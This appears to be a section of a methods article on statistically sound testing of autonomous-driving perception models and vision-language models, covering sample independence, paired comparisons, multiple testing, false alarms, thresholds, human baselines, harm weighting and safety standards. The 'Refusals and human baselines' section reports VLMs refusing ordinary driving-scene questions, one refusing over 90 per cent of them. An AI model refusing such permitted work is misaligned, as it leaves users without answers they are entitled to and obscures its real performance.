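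Whether a test gives a clear result can depend on what it counts as an independent sample. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar detectors that discard uncertain car detections to keep the share of false ones below a limit. They tested whether a cut-off chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, still met the limit in another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 gave a clear result when they counted every frame as independent, but only 5 did when they counted each recorded scene as one sample. The 150 validation scenes are too few to show that a detector meets a 1 per cent limit. Even whole scenes may not be fully independent, because some come from the same drive and share its weather.

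Recall per frame also doesn't show how long a model goes without detecting an object. A model that misses every fourth frame out of 40 has a recall of 75 per cent, and so does one that misses ten in a row. At two labelled frames per second, ten frames in a row last five seconds, in which a car at 36 kilometres per hour travels 50 metres. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of such gaps affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. A test should therefore count encounters rather than frames, and count an animal as found only if the model detects it early enough for the vehicle to stop.

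### Comparing two models, and many classes

If two models take the same test, researchers should compare their results object by object. Suppose model A finds 60 of 100 animals and model B finds 68, with each animal in its own scene. If the results are treated as separate tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for B's lead runs from −5 to 21 points, so the lead could be chance. But suppose both models found the same 59 animals, B alone found nine more, and A alone found one. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. If B alone had found 30 animals and A alone 22, the totals would be the same, but they would be only weak evidence that B is better.

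With resampling, researchers calculate the difference between the models' scores on each resampled set of scenes. This can show a difference that is unclear from the models' separate intervals. In *Collision Risk Estimation*, RiskMonitor-G, a trained collision predictor, scored 61.8 (48.8 to 72.9) with one planner, and the simple rule scored 36.6 (23.6 to 55.6). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the 25.2-point difference is 9.5 to 36.5, which excludes zero.

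The same method can also show that the data give little support for a ranking. *PlanContext* (2026) compares 23 driving models on 5,911 scenes. Among the models ranked second to seventh, the interval for the difference between each pair of adjacent models includes zero. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two training stages on 2,830 questions and finds that most of the intervals include zero.

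Testing many classes separately makes false discoveries likely. If two equally good models are compared on 18 classes, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one class shows a "significant" difference is 60 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. A paper that reports only the class on which its model improved will mislead its readers.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent chance of error by the number of classes. With 18 classes, this only about doubles the data needed. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent in every class, researchers need 586 objects per class without a miss, instead of 299. *PlanContext* also uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the differences reported. With either method, researchers should choose the classes before they see the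 results.

### False alarms and the confidence threshold

A model that reports an obstacle in every frame finds every animal. Recall therefore needs a false alarm rate beside it.

False alarms need a definition too. Braking hard for a plastic bag blowing across a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, yet a detector that draws a box around the bag and labels it correctly has made no error. Plastic bags are among the hazards in COOOL, so a system can earn credit for flagging one. A test should state in advance which objects justify braking, then count reports of objects on an empty road separately from needless braking for harmless objects.

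A results table should give the false-alarm rate per hour or kilometre of ordinary driving, because a low rate per frame can still mean frequent unnecessary braking. At ten frames per second, a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of frames affects 36 frames an hour. If each false alarm lasts nine frames, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily four times an hour.

With a lower confidence threshold, a model finds more objects but also raises more false alarms. With the same planner as above, 92.6 per cent of RiskMonitor-G's warnings were correct at a recall of 30 per cent, but only 37.2 per cent were correct at a recall of 70 per cent. In the validation frames, this amounts to roughly 12 false warnings at the lower recall and 575 at the higher.

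A low false alarm rate can be just as misleading when recall is not reported. Patel and Jung found in their frame-by-frame tests that cut-offs that kept false detections below 1 per cent in a new condition also discarded at least 71 per cent of correct detections. They therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

Researchers have to fix the threshold before the test. Suppose five animals receive confidence scores of 0.90, 0.62, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.60 gives a recall of 40 per cent, and 0.55 gives 60 per cent. Someone who has seen the scores can gain 20 percentage points by choosing the lower threshold, but the gain may not carry over to other animals. Patel and Jung used one part of their data to list possible thresholds, a second to choose one and a third to test it. They also made a dated record of their limits before computing any result. Researchers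 testing a VLM have to fix the wording of the prompt and the rule for reading its answers in the same way.

A threshold fixed in advance can still fail when conditions change. In one transfer from clear weather to rain, the average share of false detections per frame rose from 9 to 17 per cent, above the limit of 10 per cent.

### Refusals and human baselines

A VLM may also decline to answer. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) asked more than 25 VLMs about short series of driving images. The questions covered the vehicle's own motion, traffic lights and bends in the road, not rare objects. They excluded Gemini-2.5-Pro because it refused more than 90 per cent of the queries. GPT-4o often chose "none of the above", which they treat as a refusal, and scored 42 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the smaller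 GPT-4o-mini. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have since had successors.

Brusnicki and colleagues blame safety filters but did not test this explanation, and a "none of the above" answer can also reflect uncertainty. They tried other prompts and rejected them to keep conditions the same for all models.

Excluding a model hides a result that matters to anyone who might use it in a vehicle. If a VLM answers for 60 of 100 animals and names 54 correctly, it is right in 90 per cent of its answers but recognises only 54 per cent of the animals. The main figure should be 54 per cent, because a missing answer doesn't help the vehicle identify the animal. The table should also give the number of refusals, because a vehicle can slow down when its model gives no answer but may not slow down when the answer is wrong.

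In the same study, eight people provided a human baseline, scoring between 54 and 65 per cent, while the best VLM, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 57. Brusnicki and colleagues conclude that VLMs have not reached human level, but the comparison depends on how people saw the images. Five people watched animations and three saw the images arranged in a grid, as the models usually did. According to the paper's text, the best human score with grids was 56 per cent, about the same as the best model's. The results table lists 63 per cent for one of these three people, but every figure in that row is the same as in the row for someone who watched animations, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

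Even the people who watched animations got more than a third of the answers wrong. The reference answers came from written captions, and people may reasonably disagree about what counts as "high speed". A human baseline can therefore help identify unclear labels as well as difficult images. For rare objects, it would show whether an animal that the model missed was visible. The baseline needs enough people to give a stable figure, and they must see the same images as the model, without a hint that there is something to find.

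### Weighting misses by frequency and harm

A macro average treats a missed dog and a missed moose as equally important if each has its own class. A developer may instead want to know how much harm a model's errors would cause:

expected harm = Σ e(c) · m(c) · h(c) + a · b

For each class c, e(c) is the number of encounters per million kilometres, m(c) is the share of objects missed and h(c) is the average harm of a miss. The last term covers false alarms, where a is the number per million kilometres and b is the average harm of each. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that both models raise the same number of false alarms.

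| | Encounters | Harm of a miss | Missed by model A | Missed by model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 40 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Moose | 2 | 50 | 80% | 100% |

Model A's expected harm is 40 · 0.5 · 1 + 2 · 0.8 · 50 = 100, and model B's is 8 + 100 = 108. Model A is slightly better, although it misses more than twice as many dogs.

These weights are guesses. If missing a moose is 20 times as bad as missing a dog, instead of 50 times, the totals are 52 and 48, and model B is better. Nobody has measured these ratios precisely, and the number of moose encounters depends on where the vehicle drives. But leaving out the weights is also an assumption, because it treats all errors as equally bad. Brusnicki and colleagues weight their seven categories equally and call this unbiased, although it counts a wrong answer about a red light the same as one about a bend in the road.

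Researchers can instead publish the unweighted results and the weight at which the ranking changes. Here, model A is better if missing a moose is more than 30 times as bad as missing a dog. Readers can judge that more easily than totals of 100 and 108. Researchers can also require a minimum recall in every class. Patel and Jung show that if a detector meets a limit in every type of weather, it also meets the limit for any mix of weather, so nobody has to estimate how common each type is. This assumes that the test recordings represent each type of weather well.

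### What safety standards ask about rare conditions

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a driving function has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. According to Patel and Jung, it requires the remaining risk to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. Developers also have to evaluate how the system responds to "triggering conditions", specific conditions that can cause a hazardous reaction. A mattress on an unlit road could be one. The standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment, so it doesn't show whether a good result on ordinary roads would also hold in rare conditions.

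ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, requires developers to identify when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs and to report this to those who build the larger system. A detector that meets its target for cars but not for animals would seem to fall under this rule. The document also warns against splitting nearly identical frames between the training and test data.

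UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. *The missing link* (2021) outlines such an argument for perception. It sets a separate limit on dangerous errors for each set of conditions, and defines these errors over a sequence of frames. Repeatedly misplacing an oncoming car, for example, can lead to a wrong estimate of its speed and a dangerous left turn.

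Patel and Jung's test has three main outcomes for each condition: the detector meets the target, it fails, or the result is inconclusive. If it fails, the manufacturer can choose a new threshold, add another safeguard or restrict where the vehicle drives. If the result is inconclusive, developers should record more data and treat the condition as unverified. An accurate results table would list most rare objects in current road datasets as inconclusive.

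### A results table

The table below uses invented figures to show what researchers could report for one VLM. Each scene contributes one object, so the Wilson intervals need no correction for repeated frames. Refusals count as misses, and the false alarms come from separate recordings of ordinary driving.

The exact model version matters because providers change their models. Brusnicki and colleagues, for instance, list "claude-3.5-sonnet-latest", which does not identify a fixed version.

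| | Cars | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, version 2.1 of 3 September 2026 | same |
| Test date and settings | 20 September 2026; prompt and scoring rule fixed on 10 September | same |
| Class definition | cars and vans in the vehicle's lane or entering it | live animals at least 15 cm tall in the lane or entering it |
| Independent scenes | 400 | 60 |
| Objects | 400 | 60 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 388 of 400, 97% (95–98) | 39 of 60, 65% (52–76) |
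| Recall, over 50 pixels high | 297 of 300, 99% (97–100) | 24 of 30, 80% (63–90) |
| Recall, 50 pixels or less | 91 of 100, 91% (84–95) | 15 of 30, 50% (33–67) |
| Found at least 40 metres away | 360 of 400, 90% (87–93) | 21 of 60, 35% (24–48) |
| False alarms in 100 hours | 12 (6–21) | 45 (33–60) |
| Refusals | 4 of 400 | 6 of 60 |
| Found by people shown the same images | 396 of 400, 99% (97–100) | 54 of 60, 90% (80–95) |
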